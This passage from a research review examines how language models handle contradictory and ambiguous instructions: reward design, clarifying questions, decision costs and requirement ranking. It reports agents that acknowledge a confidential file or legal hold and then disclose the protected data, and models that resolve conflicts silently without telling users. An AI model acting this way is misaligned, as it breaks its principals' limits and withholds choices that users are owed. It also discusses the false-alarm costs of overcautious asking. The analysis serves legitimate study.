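GPT-4o's jump from 1% to 96% and the result in *Silent Arbitration* both fit this account. They show that models can recognise these conflicts, but not what happens during an ordinary reply. The checking prompt in ConInstruct tells the model both to look for conflicts and to stop and ask if it finds one. A model that had already noticed the conflict, but didn't mention it because it hadn't been asked to, would respond to the prompt in the same way.

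Some models notice a problem and carry on anyway. Liu and colleagues gave agents a file marked as confidential and under embargo. GPT-5.4 stated that the file was confidential, said it would do an internal analysis, and then included the protected content in its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 acknowledged a legal hold on some data and then revealed the data. In another task, a model reported that the word-counting tool it was supposed to use was missing, then completed the later steps. The models had written down what they found, so failure to check can't explain these replies. Liu and colleagues picked the cases for their distinctive behaviour and call the patterns hypotheses, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

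In tasks where the problem only appears once the agent starts using its tools, Liu and colleagues found that 74% of failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. Their conclusion that the agents mostly noticed the problem but failed to comply goes further than the logs support, because a model can have the information without recognising what it means. GPT-4o also has both sentence counts when it writes the email without mentioning the conflict. The 74% figure covers broken tools, conflicting evidence and newly discovered risks, but not requests that contradict themselves from the start.

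A better test would use the reasoning that some models write before they reply. DeepSeek-R1 writes such reasoning, detects conflicts well when asked, and usually answers without disclosing them. If its reasoning often mentioned the two sentence counts before a reply that left the conflict out, the model would be checking but not reporting what it found, whereas if the reasoning rarely mentioned them, it would be much more plausible that the model doesn't check unless asked. Finding the conflict in the reasoning would be more informative than not finding it, because written reasoning may omit factors that influenced the answer.

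### Training may favour an answer over a question

Developers train models on comparisons between replies, rewarding the kind that people or other models prefer. If the rater sees only the next message, a question such as "Five sentences or ten?" offers little compared with a reply that already contains an email, because the question becomes useful only after the user answers it, which happens after the rater has compared the replies.

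Researchers who want models to ask questions have changed this part of the training. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation with artificial users and scores a question by the accuracy of the final answer. It also notes that clarifying questions remain scarce in practice. These methods are consistent with the idea that ordinary training undervalues questions, but teaching models to ask them doesn't prove why they rarely did so before.

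Training examples can have a similar effect. According to *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), the people who write fine-tuning examples usually write ideal answers to accurate, well-formed prompts. A model trained on these examples rarely sees a prompt where the best response is to point out a problem with the prompt itself.

One category in their benchmark, Question Correction, contains questions that are inaccurate or have no reasonable answer. Many models do badly on it. In English, Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning scores 29.6%, compared with 67.2% across all eight categories. The version of Qwen3 235B trained to reason at length scores 5.9%, while the ordinary version scores 34.8%, even though the reasoning version does better overall (54.2% against 40.3%). The smaller Qwen3 30B shows the same pattern. There are only 45 such questions in English, and some reasoning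 models do much better, including GPT-5 at 60.0%. A faulty question also isn't the same as a contradictory request. Still, the Qwen3 scores are a reason to doubt that more reasoning alone will make models challenge what users ask.

Liu and colleagues cite a similar result from AbstentionBench, a collection of about 35,000 unanswerable questions. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24% worse at declining to answer them.

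Liu and colleagues' data also suggest that training may affect how readily a model refuses or asks. Between DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, discrimination barely changed ($d'$ of 1.27 and 1.32), but the newer model needed stronger evidence before refusing or asking. Liu and colleagues note that training that rewards action would produce this pattern. The threshold also clusters by company, with Anthropic's models the readiest to hold back on average and Google's the least ready. Differences in the companies' training could explain this, but so could other differences between their models.

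Perhaps stronger evidence comes from a condition that added one sentence to the prompt, stating that agents "may ask the user a clarifying question or decline" if they couldn't complete the request correctly or if an important detail was unclear. Across all eight kinds of problem, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's success on tasks where it should hold back from 44.0% to 65.5%. Such a large improvement without an instruction to check anything suggests that the model was probably already leaving some questions unasked, although mentioning unclear details may also have prompted it to look for them.

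The permission didn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.7 already held back often, and the permission raised its false alarms from 18.8% to 29.1% of feasible tasks. A stronger prompt, which required agents to check that the request was consistent, raised its false alarms to 40.7% and lowered its share of correct pairs from 59.1% to 51.2%. Gemini 3 Flash did best with the stronger prompt, which raised its share of correct pairs from 40.1% to 62.9%.

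None of these results isolates the effect of preference training. A controlled comparison could do so by training two copies of the same model on the same requests, showing raters only the next reply for one copy and the whole conversation, including the finished email, for the other. If the first copy disclosed far fewer contradictions, that would directly support the explanation. For now, it is a plausible account of a pattern that several studies have observed.

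### Rewards for coming close

The third explanation concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several replies to an instruction and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score gives partial credit, a model might learn to partly satisfy every requirement instead of choosing between them.

Rewards that give partial credit are common. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trains a small Qwen3 model on about 900 tasks, each with a checklist of 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. GPT-5-mini judges each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria the reply meets. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) also averages over requirements. It scores each soft requirement, such as tone, by the estimated probability that the reply meets it, so a reply can earn 0.6 of a point for one requirement.

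The main alternative is an all-or-nothing reward, which, like the all-pass rate, credits a reply only if it meets every requirement. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) warns that both this and the averaged reward have drawbacks in training, and *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) explains them. The all-or-nothing reward is sparse, since a model may never produce a complete success to learn from. At the 1.4% all-pass rate that Vasileva found for twelve requirements, sixteen independent attempts would include a complete success only about a fifth of the time. The averaged reward provides more feedback but is ambiguous, because two replies that meet different requirements can earn the same score.

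We can calculate how these rewards would score responses to the contradictory email request. Suppose the request has ten requirements, including the two sentence counts, and every email meets the other eight, while a clarifying question with no email meets none of the ten.

| Reward | Five sentences | Seven sentences | Question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of requirements met | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
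| Average credit, falling with squared distance | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average credit, falling exponentially | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0 |

(In the third row, credit for a sentence count is $1-(d/5)^2$ for an email $d$ sentences away from it, and in the fourth it is $e^{-d/5}$.)

Only the squared version scores the compromise highest, for the same reason that squared penalties did in the earlier calculation. The most obvious form of partial credit, the share of requirements met, gives the five-sentence email a higher score. So partial credit by itself doesn't train a model to blend two contradictory counts.

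The last column matters more for disclosure because every reward that gives partial credit gives some to an email and none to a question. A model trained on contradictory requests with any of these rewards would therefore learn to answer. Admitting the contradiction would add no credit either, unless disclosure were on the checklist. These rewards therefore explain silence about the conflict better than they explain blending. The all-or-nothing reward gives every reply to a contradictory request zero, so the model learns nothing from that request about how to respond.

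Soft requirements are more vulnerable to blending. For example, with invented numbers, if a user asks for both a formal and an informal tone, a scoring model might give a plainly formal email a probability of 0.95 for formal and 0.05 for informal, for a total of 1. If it gives an email with an ambiguous tone 0.6 for each, the total is 1.2. A model trained on these totals would learn to write ambiguous emails. Whether real scoring models produce such scores would need to be tested.

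In *AdvancedIF* (2025), a model trained with the all-or-nothing reward scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for one trained on the share of criteria met and 55.7 for one trained on an equal mix of the two. The paper hypothesizes that the all-or-nothing reward pushes a model to meet every criterion rather than only some. It also notes that this reward matches how instruction-following benchmarks score replies, so part of the advantage may come from training on the same quantity that the test measures. The scores measure overall performance, so they don't show whether rewarding the share of criteria met produced more compromise outputs.

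Other teams have designed rewards to avoid the problem. *ScopeIF* (2026) gives graded credit for near misses but warns that, with a plain average, partial scores could add up to more than fully meeting requirements. Three near misses worth 0.6 each, for example, beat one complete success and two total failures. Its solution is to count the requirements that a reply fully meets and add only the *average* credit for those it misses:

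$$R=\frac{m+\bar g}{k},\qquad 0\le\bar g<1,$$

where $m$ is the number of requirements met, $k$ the total number and $\bar g$ the average credit for the missed ones. Near misses can then never be worth as much as one more requirement met. With the exponential credit from the table, the five-sentence email still scores 0.94, but the seven-sentence email drops to 0.86.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses a related fault. If every criterion earns a fixed share of the reward, a model can earn reward from the easy ones and neglect the one that matters. The paper's method groups criteria and rewards a group only when a reply meets every criterion in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) is stricter and sets the reward to zero if a reply fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

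These two designs work well when the requirements are compatible, but not for the email. If both sentence counts belong to the same group, no email can earn that group's reward, so a five-sentence email scores no better than a seven-sentence one. If both counts are essential, every email gets zero. In both cases, a rule meant to stop a model from sacrificing important requirements also removes its reason to meet one count exactly rather than compromise between the two.

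Contradictory requests may be too rare in training for any of this to affect them directly. Ren and colleagues, for instance, filter them out. The effect would then have to carry over from difficult but possible instructions, where a model might learn to get near every target because that usually earns more reward, but this is conjecture. A fairly cheap experiment could test it by training two copies of a model on the same compatible instructions, one with squared credit and the other with ScopeIF's reward, and then giving both the email request. If squared credit teaches a general habit of compromise, the first copy should write more emails of seven or eight sentences, even after correcting for how often each copy miscounts.

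## Ambiguous and underspecified requests: guessing, covering several readings, or asking

When requirements contradict each other, every possible response breaks at least one of them. An ambiguous request can be fully satisfied, because the user means one of the readings, but the model doesn't know which one. An underspecified request poses the same problem, except that the model is missing a fact that could have several values.

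*Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga et al., 2026) tests models on questions about Indian mutual funds, such as "What are the returns of HDFC Flexi Cap Fund?" The question doesn't specify the fund's Direct plan or its Regular plan, which own the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, the Direct plan returned 14.72% a year and the Regular plan 13.97%.

A model can answer each reading separately and label both figures, so the investor can pick the one that applies. If it blends the readings instead, it might report the average, about 14.35%, which isn't the return of either plan, and the investor can't work out the right figure from it.

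How much this matters depends on why the investor wants the figure. The average is within 0.4 percentage points of both returns, and Yadav and colleagues accept figures within 5% of the true value, or about 0.7 points here. A program that checked only the number would therefore accept the average for either plan. That may be good enough for someone who wants a rough idea of the fund's performance, but not for someone checking a statement. On an investment of Rs. 1 million, the final values of the two plans differ by about Rs. 29,300.

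### What each response costs

Suppose a request has two readings, and the model gives the more likely one probability $p$. The user's loss is 0 if the model answers the right reading, $L$ if it answers the wrong one, $c$ if the user has to reply to a clarifying question, and $h$ under either reading if the model gives a blended answer. The last column uses $p=0.6$, $L=10$ and $c=1$.

| Response | Expected cost | Example |
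|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | $(1-p)L$ | 4 |
| Ask, then answer | $c$ | 1 |
| Blend the readings | $h$ | $h$ |

Asking is better than guessing whenever $c<(1-p)L$, which in the example is when the model is less than 90% sure of the reading. Blending is better than asking only if $h$ is below 1, meaning that the blend does less than a tenth of the damage of a wrong guess.

Few blends are that harmless. Suppose the blend lies halfway between the readings, and the penalty grows with some power of the distance, reaching 10 for a complete miss. A proportional penalty gives $h=5$, a squared one 2.5 and a cubed one 1.25. $h$ doesn't fall below 1 until the fourth power, where it is about 0.6. So the squared penalties that favoured a seven-sentence email earlier justify a blend only when the model can't ask, for instance in a job that runs overnight. The blend is then better than guessing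 because its penalty is 2.5 rather than 4.

When a limit is sharp, the blend does as much damage as a wrong guess, so $h=L=10$. Someone who asks for exactly five sentences and at least ten may have mistyped one of the numbers, in which case the model is again unsure what the user means. If only the intended length will do, a guess does 4 units of damage on average, while a seven-sentence email always does 10.

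A model can also answer the likelier reading, state its assumption, and let the user correct it. If a correction carries a loss of $r$, the expected loss is $(1-p)r$. With $r=2$, this is 0.8, which is lower than the loss from asking because 60% of users get what they wanted without an interruption. Stating the assumption is better than asking as long as $r$ is below $c/(1-p)$, or 2.5 in the example.

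However, the user has to notice the mistake. If users catch a wrong assumption with probability $q$ and otherwise bear the full loss, the expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,[\,q\,r+(1-q)\,L\,].$$

With the same numbers, stating the assumption is better than asking only if users catch at least about 94% of wrong assumptions. Users may miss a note at the bottom of a long reply, so the assumption should go beside the figure it affects. For irreversible actions, such as cancelling a flight, $r$ is close to $L$ and stating the assumption afterwards hardly helps.

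Answering each interpretation separately gives the user more to read. Two labelled returns take only a few seconds, but reading two versions of a long report, or ten versions of anything, can easily take longer than answering a clarifying question.

Questions can fail too, because the user may not know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studies vague software requests, therefore counts a question as good only if it bears on the task's success and a typical user can answer it. If the user can answer with probability $a$ and the model otherwise guesses, the expected loss from asking is $c+(1-a)(1-p)L$. Lowering $a$ from 1 to 0.7 raises this loss from 1 to 2.2, which is still less than the expected loss from guessing at once.

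### When a hedge is the rational choice

Philosophers have an example in which the right choice is certainly not the best option. It is most widely known from *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991), although Donald Regan introduced its structure in 1980. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) presents a version by Michael Zimmerman that assigns numbers to the outcomes.

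Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug B is certain to cure him partially. Either A or C would cure him completely, but the other would kill him, and on her evidence each is equally likely to be the cure.

| Choice | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 |
| Drug B | partial cure (40) | 40 |
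| Drug C | complete cure (50) or death (−100) | −25 |
| No drug | permanent illness (0) | 0 |

Jill should prescribe B, even though she knows that either A or C is better. Prescribing B is 10 worse than a complete cure and a wrong guess is 150 worse, so guessing between A and C is 75 worse on average. She would have to be more than 93% sure which drug cures for guessing to make sense. If a test could identify the right drug at a loss of less than 10, she should order it, but the example doesn't offer one.

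Someone could defend a compromise output in the same way. The model doesn't know which reading is right, so it picks an output that is best under neither but tolerable under both. The argument is sound, but Drug B is a separate treatment, not half a dose of A mixed with half a dose of C, and it works nearly as well as the cure whichever of the other drugs is deadly.

An assistant unsure whether "clean up my desktop" means tidying the files or deleting them could move them all into one folder. This clears the screen without losing anything, and a user who wanted the files gone can then delete the folder. Deleting half the files, the blend described earlier, would satisfy neither reading.

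Jackson's reasoning therefore applies to a request if some output does reasonably well under every plausible reading, a wrong guess would do far more harm than that output, and the model can neither ask nor correct itself easily. An explanation for a reader of unknown expertise often qualifies, because brief definitions help a beginner and barely slow an expert. A seven-sentence email doesn't qualify if the user's limits are strict.

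The example also treats the probabilities as known. Zimmerman uses it to argue that people morally ought to do whatever has the greatest expected value. Smith agrees that Jill should prescribe B but rejects this conclusion, and describes another doctor, Harry, who can't estimate any probabilities. A reliable colleague has told Harry that giving no treatment doesn't maximise expected value. But the worst outcome without treatment is −30, compared with −110 and −160 for the two treatments. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still choose no treatment.

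A model that can't estimate $p$ is in Harry's position, but it can still minimise the worst case, which requires no probabilities. This rule is very cautious. In the earlier example, a model following it would choose any blend with $h$ below 10 over a guess, even if the guess would be right 99% of the time and so have an average loss of only 0.1. The rule makes sense mainly when a wrong guess would be disastrous and the model can't tell which reading is more likely.

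### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

A rule for when to guess, cover several readings or ask doesn't help a model that doesn't notice the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions. Annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous and rewritten each of those as separate questions with one reading each, about 4.3 per original question on average.

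In one test, the models responded to the questions, and a judge (GPT-5 nano) classified each reply as an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification. In another, the models had to say whether each question was ambiguous.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks for clarification when answering ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
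| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

No model asked for clarification on more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models often know a question is ambiguous but don't show it, though the second column suggests that "know" is too strong. GPT-4o's discrimination ($d'$) is only about 0.55 here, compared with about 2.2 for contradictory instructions in ConInstruct. GPT-4.1 called 52% of the rewritten questions ambiguous, although annotators had written them to have a single reading. If it asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would interrupt about half of the clear requests.

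Some of those false alarms may be labeling errors. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) would not use AmbigQA's labels without checking them by hand, partly because its annotators disagreed about how much ambiguity counts.

The answering test's prompt told models to answer, which discourages clarifying questions, and the judge's categories don't distinguish a reply that lists several readings from one that picks a reading without saying so. The judge also labeled replies inconsistently. It recorded an answer in 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions, a clarifying question in 0.3% and no refusals, but classed only 91.7% as containing just an answer. Even if all the other replies contained a clarifying question, GPT-4.1 would have asked one in only 8.3% of its replies.

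When the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, they answered more accurately and asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The passages also made GPT-4o less likely to call any question ambiguous, but its ability to distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones rose slightly, to about 0.68. The passages seem to have raised GPT-4o's threshold for calling a question ambiguous more than they reduced its ability to recognize ambiguity.

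### How many wrong answers come from the question

Huang and colleagues examine how often missing information makes a correct answer look wrong. The question in their title, taken from a standard benchmark, asks for the richest club in the championship without specifying which championship, which year or what "richest" means. The benchmark's answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

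One study used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to classify 3,824 questions from four benchmarks as fully specified or underspecified. The model labelled 15.9% of questions as underspecified in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions each combine several facts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the underspecified questions in all four benchmarks.

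These shares are rough because the classifier averages about 74% accuracy on questions with known labels. If it wrongly flagged 26% of clear questions, it would flag 26% of a benchmark with no underspecified questions, which is more than it flagged in TriviaQA. Its error rate must therefore be lower on quiz questions, but measuring how much lower would require checking them by hand.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions to make them specific, and each model answered the other's rewrites. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the expected answer.

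| Benchmark | GPT-4o, original → rewritten | Gemini 2.5 Flash, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons. However, the rewriting models had access to the expected answers, so they could choose the matching reading and could also have added hints. Huang and colleagues call the result an upper bound for this reason. They also checked that the rewritten questions share few words with the answers, which rules out simple copying but not hints worded differently.

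Asking the user wouldn't have resolved every question the classifier flagged. For example, it flagged a FRAMES question about who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed a Hungarian composer's father, because historical accounts disagree about which disease it was. The user probably doesn't know either, so the model can only report the disagreement.

### Current models and financial questions

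The models in both of those studies are fairly old. Yadav and colleagues include newer ones in their study of frame collapse, their term for when a model silently resolves an ambiguous question.

In one study, a lookup tool returned a single figure with a vague label. When GPT-4.1 was asked for a fund category's net inflow, it received the value 84,955 in a field named "growth" and reported that amount as the inflow. The field held the change in total assets, which was 2.9 times the true inflow. Three models gave wrong answers in 96 of 126 such cases, but in only 7 of 126 when they received every candidate figure with a proper label. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, was wrong in 38 of 126 and flagged the problem or asked for clarification in 88.

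Another study gave eleven current models the returns of both plans for ten funds and left either the plan or the way of investing unspecified. Two models extracted the content of each answer, and the counts include only answers on which they agreed. Of 713 such answers, 149 picked one reading without saying so, and five models produced 140 of those. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always mentioned the unspecified choice in these answers, but they also did the extracting. If every answer on which they disagreed were counted as failing to mention the choice, the failure rate in the tests with tools would be up to 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 and up to 30% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

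Answers that showed both plans usually followed the column order of the data, with the plan in the first column coming first in 130 of 145 answers. Swapping the columns changed which plan came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs. This is a mild fault, since both figures are present and labeled, but a hurried reader may stop at the first one.

Yadav and colleagues don't describe any failures in which a model averaged the two returns. When a table already gives a figure for each reading, copying one or both is easier than calculating a third. Compromise outputs may be more likely for features such as length or tone, which the model has to set itself.

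Sometimes the missing fact is already on file. In a third study, the amount an investor would receive depended on whether they lived in India, which an agent could look up. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked it up without a reminder and answered correctly in all 20 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the team chose because it had failed in earlier trials, gave the resident's figure in 20 of 20 runs when the file didn't say where the investor lived. Looking up a fact requires nothing from the user, so an agent should try that before it asks or guesses.

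A prompt telling one small model to check whether the data matched the question reduced its wrong answers from 38 to 9 on 53 questions with vaguely labelled data. However, the number of times it asked the user a question rose from 1 to 33, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to none. When the data had proper labels and no question was necessary, the model still asked one in 21 of 53 cases.

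Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad an unnecessary question is compared with a wrong answer. On a wider set of 107 answers, the reported penalties imply about 20 wrong answers and 26 unnecessary questions with the check, compared with about 47 wrong answers without it. The check is the best policy only if an unnecessary question is at least half as bad as a wrong answer and no worse than about as bad. Below half, always asking is better. At the one-tenth used in the earlier example, it would be much better, provided that each question is equally bad however often the model asks, but real users would probably lose patience.

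### Ambiguity that depends on the model

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) argue that the same question can be ambiguous for one model and not for another. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question is ambiguous for a model that knows both films, but not for a model that knows only the newer one and so has one answer to give.

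One approach defines a question's *world ambiguity* as the number of correct answers it has across all its readings, and its *model ambiguity* as the number of those answers a given model can produce. A model that can produce none of them should abstain, a model that can produce one should give it, and a model that can produce two or more should ask for clarification.

Their method, CircleClar, estimates the second number without access to a model's internals:

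1. The model lists all plausible answers to the question, several times over.
2. For each answer, it writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, such as one naming the 1967 film.
3. It answers each specific question several times, and CircleClar keeps the original answer only if the model returns to it often enough.

The third step removes many invented answers but can't add any that the model failed to list. The team tested four models on two sets of ambiguous factual questions and one set of database requests. CircleClar recovered the set of answers best in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. On 100 carefully checked questions, it scored 74.1 with GPT-5.4 mini, compared with 63.9 for the best alternative. With the stronger GPT-5.5, it scored 68.9, compared with 68.5 for a single request to list the answers and 77.9 for a rival method.

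The rule for acting on these estimates is less convincing than the distinction. A model that has information about only the 2016 film would answer "Scarlett Johansson", but the user may have meant the 1967 film, so the expected loss is still $(1-p)L$. Naming the film in the answer would let the user spot the mistake. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their count leaves out readings that a model can identify but can't answer. The count also ignores how likely each reading is, so a model would ask for clarification even if 99% of users meant the same film.

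### What asking gains in software projects

Guessing does the most harm when a model builds something large on the guess. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 programming tasks created from real jobs that each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The coding agent receives an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, but only before it starts to build. A task counts as a success only if the finished software passes every test.

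| Agent | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking clarifying questions closed 62% of the gap between performance without questions and performance with full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the nine models tested, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

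The success rate doesn't include the cost of asking questions, but the cost rule gives the limit below which asking is worthwhile. For GPT-5.6 Luna, asking turned failure into success in 43 of every 100 tasks. If a failed project loses $4,000, asking is worthwhile as long as the whole conversation, including the client's time, costs less than $1,720 per project. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the limit is $1,360.

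These limits are probably too generous. The tests require particular input and output formats, which an agent often has to learn from the client. An agent that asks no questions may therefore fail with a program that a real client could use after a small change. The simulated client also has the complete requirements, which few real clients have, and another model checks its replies before the agent sees them.

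Agents can still get a hidden requirement wrong after the client's answers have fully explained it. When Li and colleagues quizzed agents afterwards, the error rate on such requirements was 2.8% to 6.4%, depending on the agent.

Agents in this experiment were told to ask, so the results don't show whether they can tell when a question is necessary. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to make that decision, reports that its agent asked a question for 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Other methods that asked about vague instructions equally often differed considerably in how often they chose correctly, because an agent that always asks will catch every vague instruction but also question the clear ones.

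*CONTRA* (2026) selects which clarifying questions to ask. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has a model write several programs for the same request and asks the user about differences in their behaviour, but many of its questions are unnecessary. *CONTRA* filters out questions that are redundant or wouldn't change what the program does, and uses each reply to decide whether to ask another. With four coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones.

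## Rules for deciding which requirement gives way

A model can't always ask the user which requirement should give way, and a user who sets a dozen requirements may not want a question about every conflict. If the requirements are ranked, the model can resolve conflicts itself. It goes through them from highest to lowest, keeps each one that an output could meet along with those already kept, and drops the rest.

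Suppose three sources set requirements for the email about a product demo. The company's standing instructions rank first, the user's message second, and a colleague's template third. The user has told the model to follow the template where possible.

| Source | Requirement | Kept? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | At most eight sentences | Yes | Nothing ranks above it |
| User | At least ten sentences | No | The company allows only eight |
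| User | Fewer than ten words in each sentence | Yes | Fits the company's limit |
| User | "demo" in lowercase | Yes | Conflicts with nothing |
| Template | Exactly five sentences | Yes | Five is within the limit of eight |
| Template | At least sixty words | No | Five sentences of nine words make forty-five |

The result is an email of five short sentences. It follows the template's sentence count but not the user's count, even though the user ranks above the template, because only the user's count conflicted with the company's.

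The last two rows depend on the order within the template. If the sixty words come first, the model keeps them and drops "exactly five", and the email has seven or eight sentences. The ranking of the three sources doesn't settle which requirement to drop. In Fungwacharakorn and colleagues' formal version, one set of kept requirements beats another if, at the highest level where they differ, it contains everything the other keeps and more. Neither email beats the other by that test, so the model needs a second rule to break the tie.

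If the model goes through the requirements in ranked order and keeps each one that is compatible with those already kept, it always ends with a maximal satisfiable subset, because every requirement it dropped conflicts with those it kept. Any maximal satisfiable subset can be reached this way by ranking its members first. In the original request, the only conflict is between five sentences and at least ten, so every ranking gives either five sentences or at least ten, rather than a compromise such as seven.

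The drawback of ranking requirements is that no number of lower ones can outweigh a higher one. If the company's length limit leaves no room for twenty details the user wanted, all twenty may have to go. That is reasonable when the limit has a legal purpose, but rather harsh when it is only house style.

### Four ways to rank requirements

*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) lists three ways that researchers commonly rank norms for groups of software agents. One can prefer the norm from the higher authority (*lex superior*), the more recent norm (*lex posterior*) or the more specific one (*lex specialis*). One can also rank requirements by their importance to the user, as DOC did for the football schedule.

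| Rule | What the model has to know | Choice between "exactly five" and "at least ten" |
|---|---|---|
| Higher authority | Who set each requirement | None, because the same user set both |
| Later instruction | The order of the requirements | At least ten |
| More specific instruction | Which one covers fewer cases | None, because both cover this one email |
| Greater importance | What the user cares about most | Unknown until the user explains |

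Only the later-instruction rule gives an answer here, and it is a weak one. The rule makes sense because people change their minds. Someone who asks for five sentences on Monday and ten on Tuesday has probably done so, but someone who asks for both in one message has more likely made a mistake. (Models do tend to follow the later of two contradictory requirements, as ConInstruct found.)

The rule that favors the later instruction can also conflict with the rule that favors the more specific one. Olson and colleagues use the example of someone who first says "You must help cook vegetables" and then "You cannot cook vegetables". The first statement is more specific, because helping is one way of cooking, but the second is more recent. They treat the second as withdrawing the first completely. If the order is reversed, the two rules agree, because the later statement is also the more specific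 one and makes an exception for helping.

They go further and call the preference for specific norms a "red herring". In their account, an obligation extends to more general actions, so someone who must help cook must also cook. A prohibition extends to more specific ones, so someone who can't cook can't help cook either. "You must cook" and "You cannot cook vegetables" therefore don't conflict, because cooking something else satisfies both. The specific norm only seems to override the general one. Likewise, a requirement to open an email with a greeting doesn't conflict with a ban on informal greetings, because a formal greeting satisfies both.

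This is a useful check before dropping a requirement, but it doesn't show that the later norm should win in a real conflict. Olson and colleagues' axioms let only later statements cancel earlier ones, so their proofs assume that priority from the start. The assumption suits their subject, one person whose wishes change over time, better than it suits a company's rulebook. Suppose a company requires emails to developers to list prices, and a month later bans prices from emails in general. Under the axioms, the ban removes prices from every email. But whoever wrote it may have forgotten the developers, in which case the older exception should stand. Olson and colleagues note that an earlier theory by Horty, which had more to do with law, treated norms as an unordered set.

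Authority and importance can also conflict. The company may prefer eight sentences for neatness, while the user needs ten because the developer has asked ten questions. Ranking by authority would drop the user's requirement, even though it matters more.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI ranks mainly by authority. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), every instruction has a level of authority, including the instructions in the document itself, and a higher level overrides a lower one. *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, a Wikipedia article, lists five levels:

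- *root*, for fundamental rules that nobody can override;
- *system*, for rules that OpenAI sets through system messages;
- *developer*, for instructions from companies that build on the models;
- *user*, for instructions from the person using the product;
- *guideline*, for defaults that the levels above can override even without saying so.

In the example with three sources, the company is the developer, so its limit of eight sentences beats the user's ten.

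A model can't use authority to choose between two requirements from the same user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes the tie-break as favoring explicit instructions over implicit ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones. Both sentence counts in the contradictory email are explicit, so the later one applies and the model would write at least ten sentences. However, it could do this without telling the user that it had made a choice.

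The chain of command also covers underspecified instructions. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this matters most for agents, which have to fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects. Much is left to the model's judgment, including whether two instructions really conflict, whether a user's wording has implicitly replaced a default, and whether a missing detail is worth asking about. For a request to clean up a desktop, the document advises asking clarifying questions "as appropriate", which doesn't establish when a question is worth asking.

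OpenAI revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. A request for an impossible email arguably contains such a premise, because the user assumes the email can be written.

### Whether models keep the higher-ranked requirement

A published ranking is useful only if models follow it, and the older models tested in *Control Illusion* mostly didn't. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 newer model configurations. One part of the benchmark has 499 scenarios in which the system message sets a rule and the user asks for something that would break it. For instance, the system message bans the word "example" and the user asks the model to say it. The model passes if it keeps to the rule.

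For 99 of these conflicts, the team worded the rule in three ways. The first only states the rule. The second adds firmer language, such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override it. The third also tells the model exactly how to refuse, and a reply then passes only if it both obeys the rule and gives the prescribed refusal.

| Model | Plain rule | Firmer wording | Firmer wording and scripted refusal |
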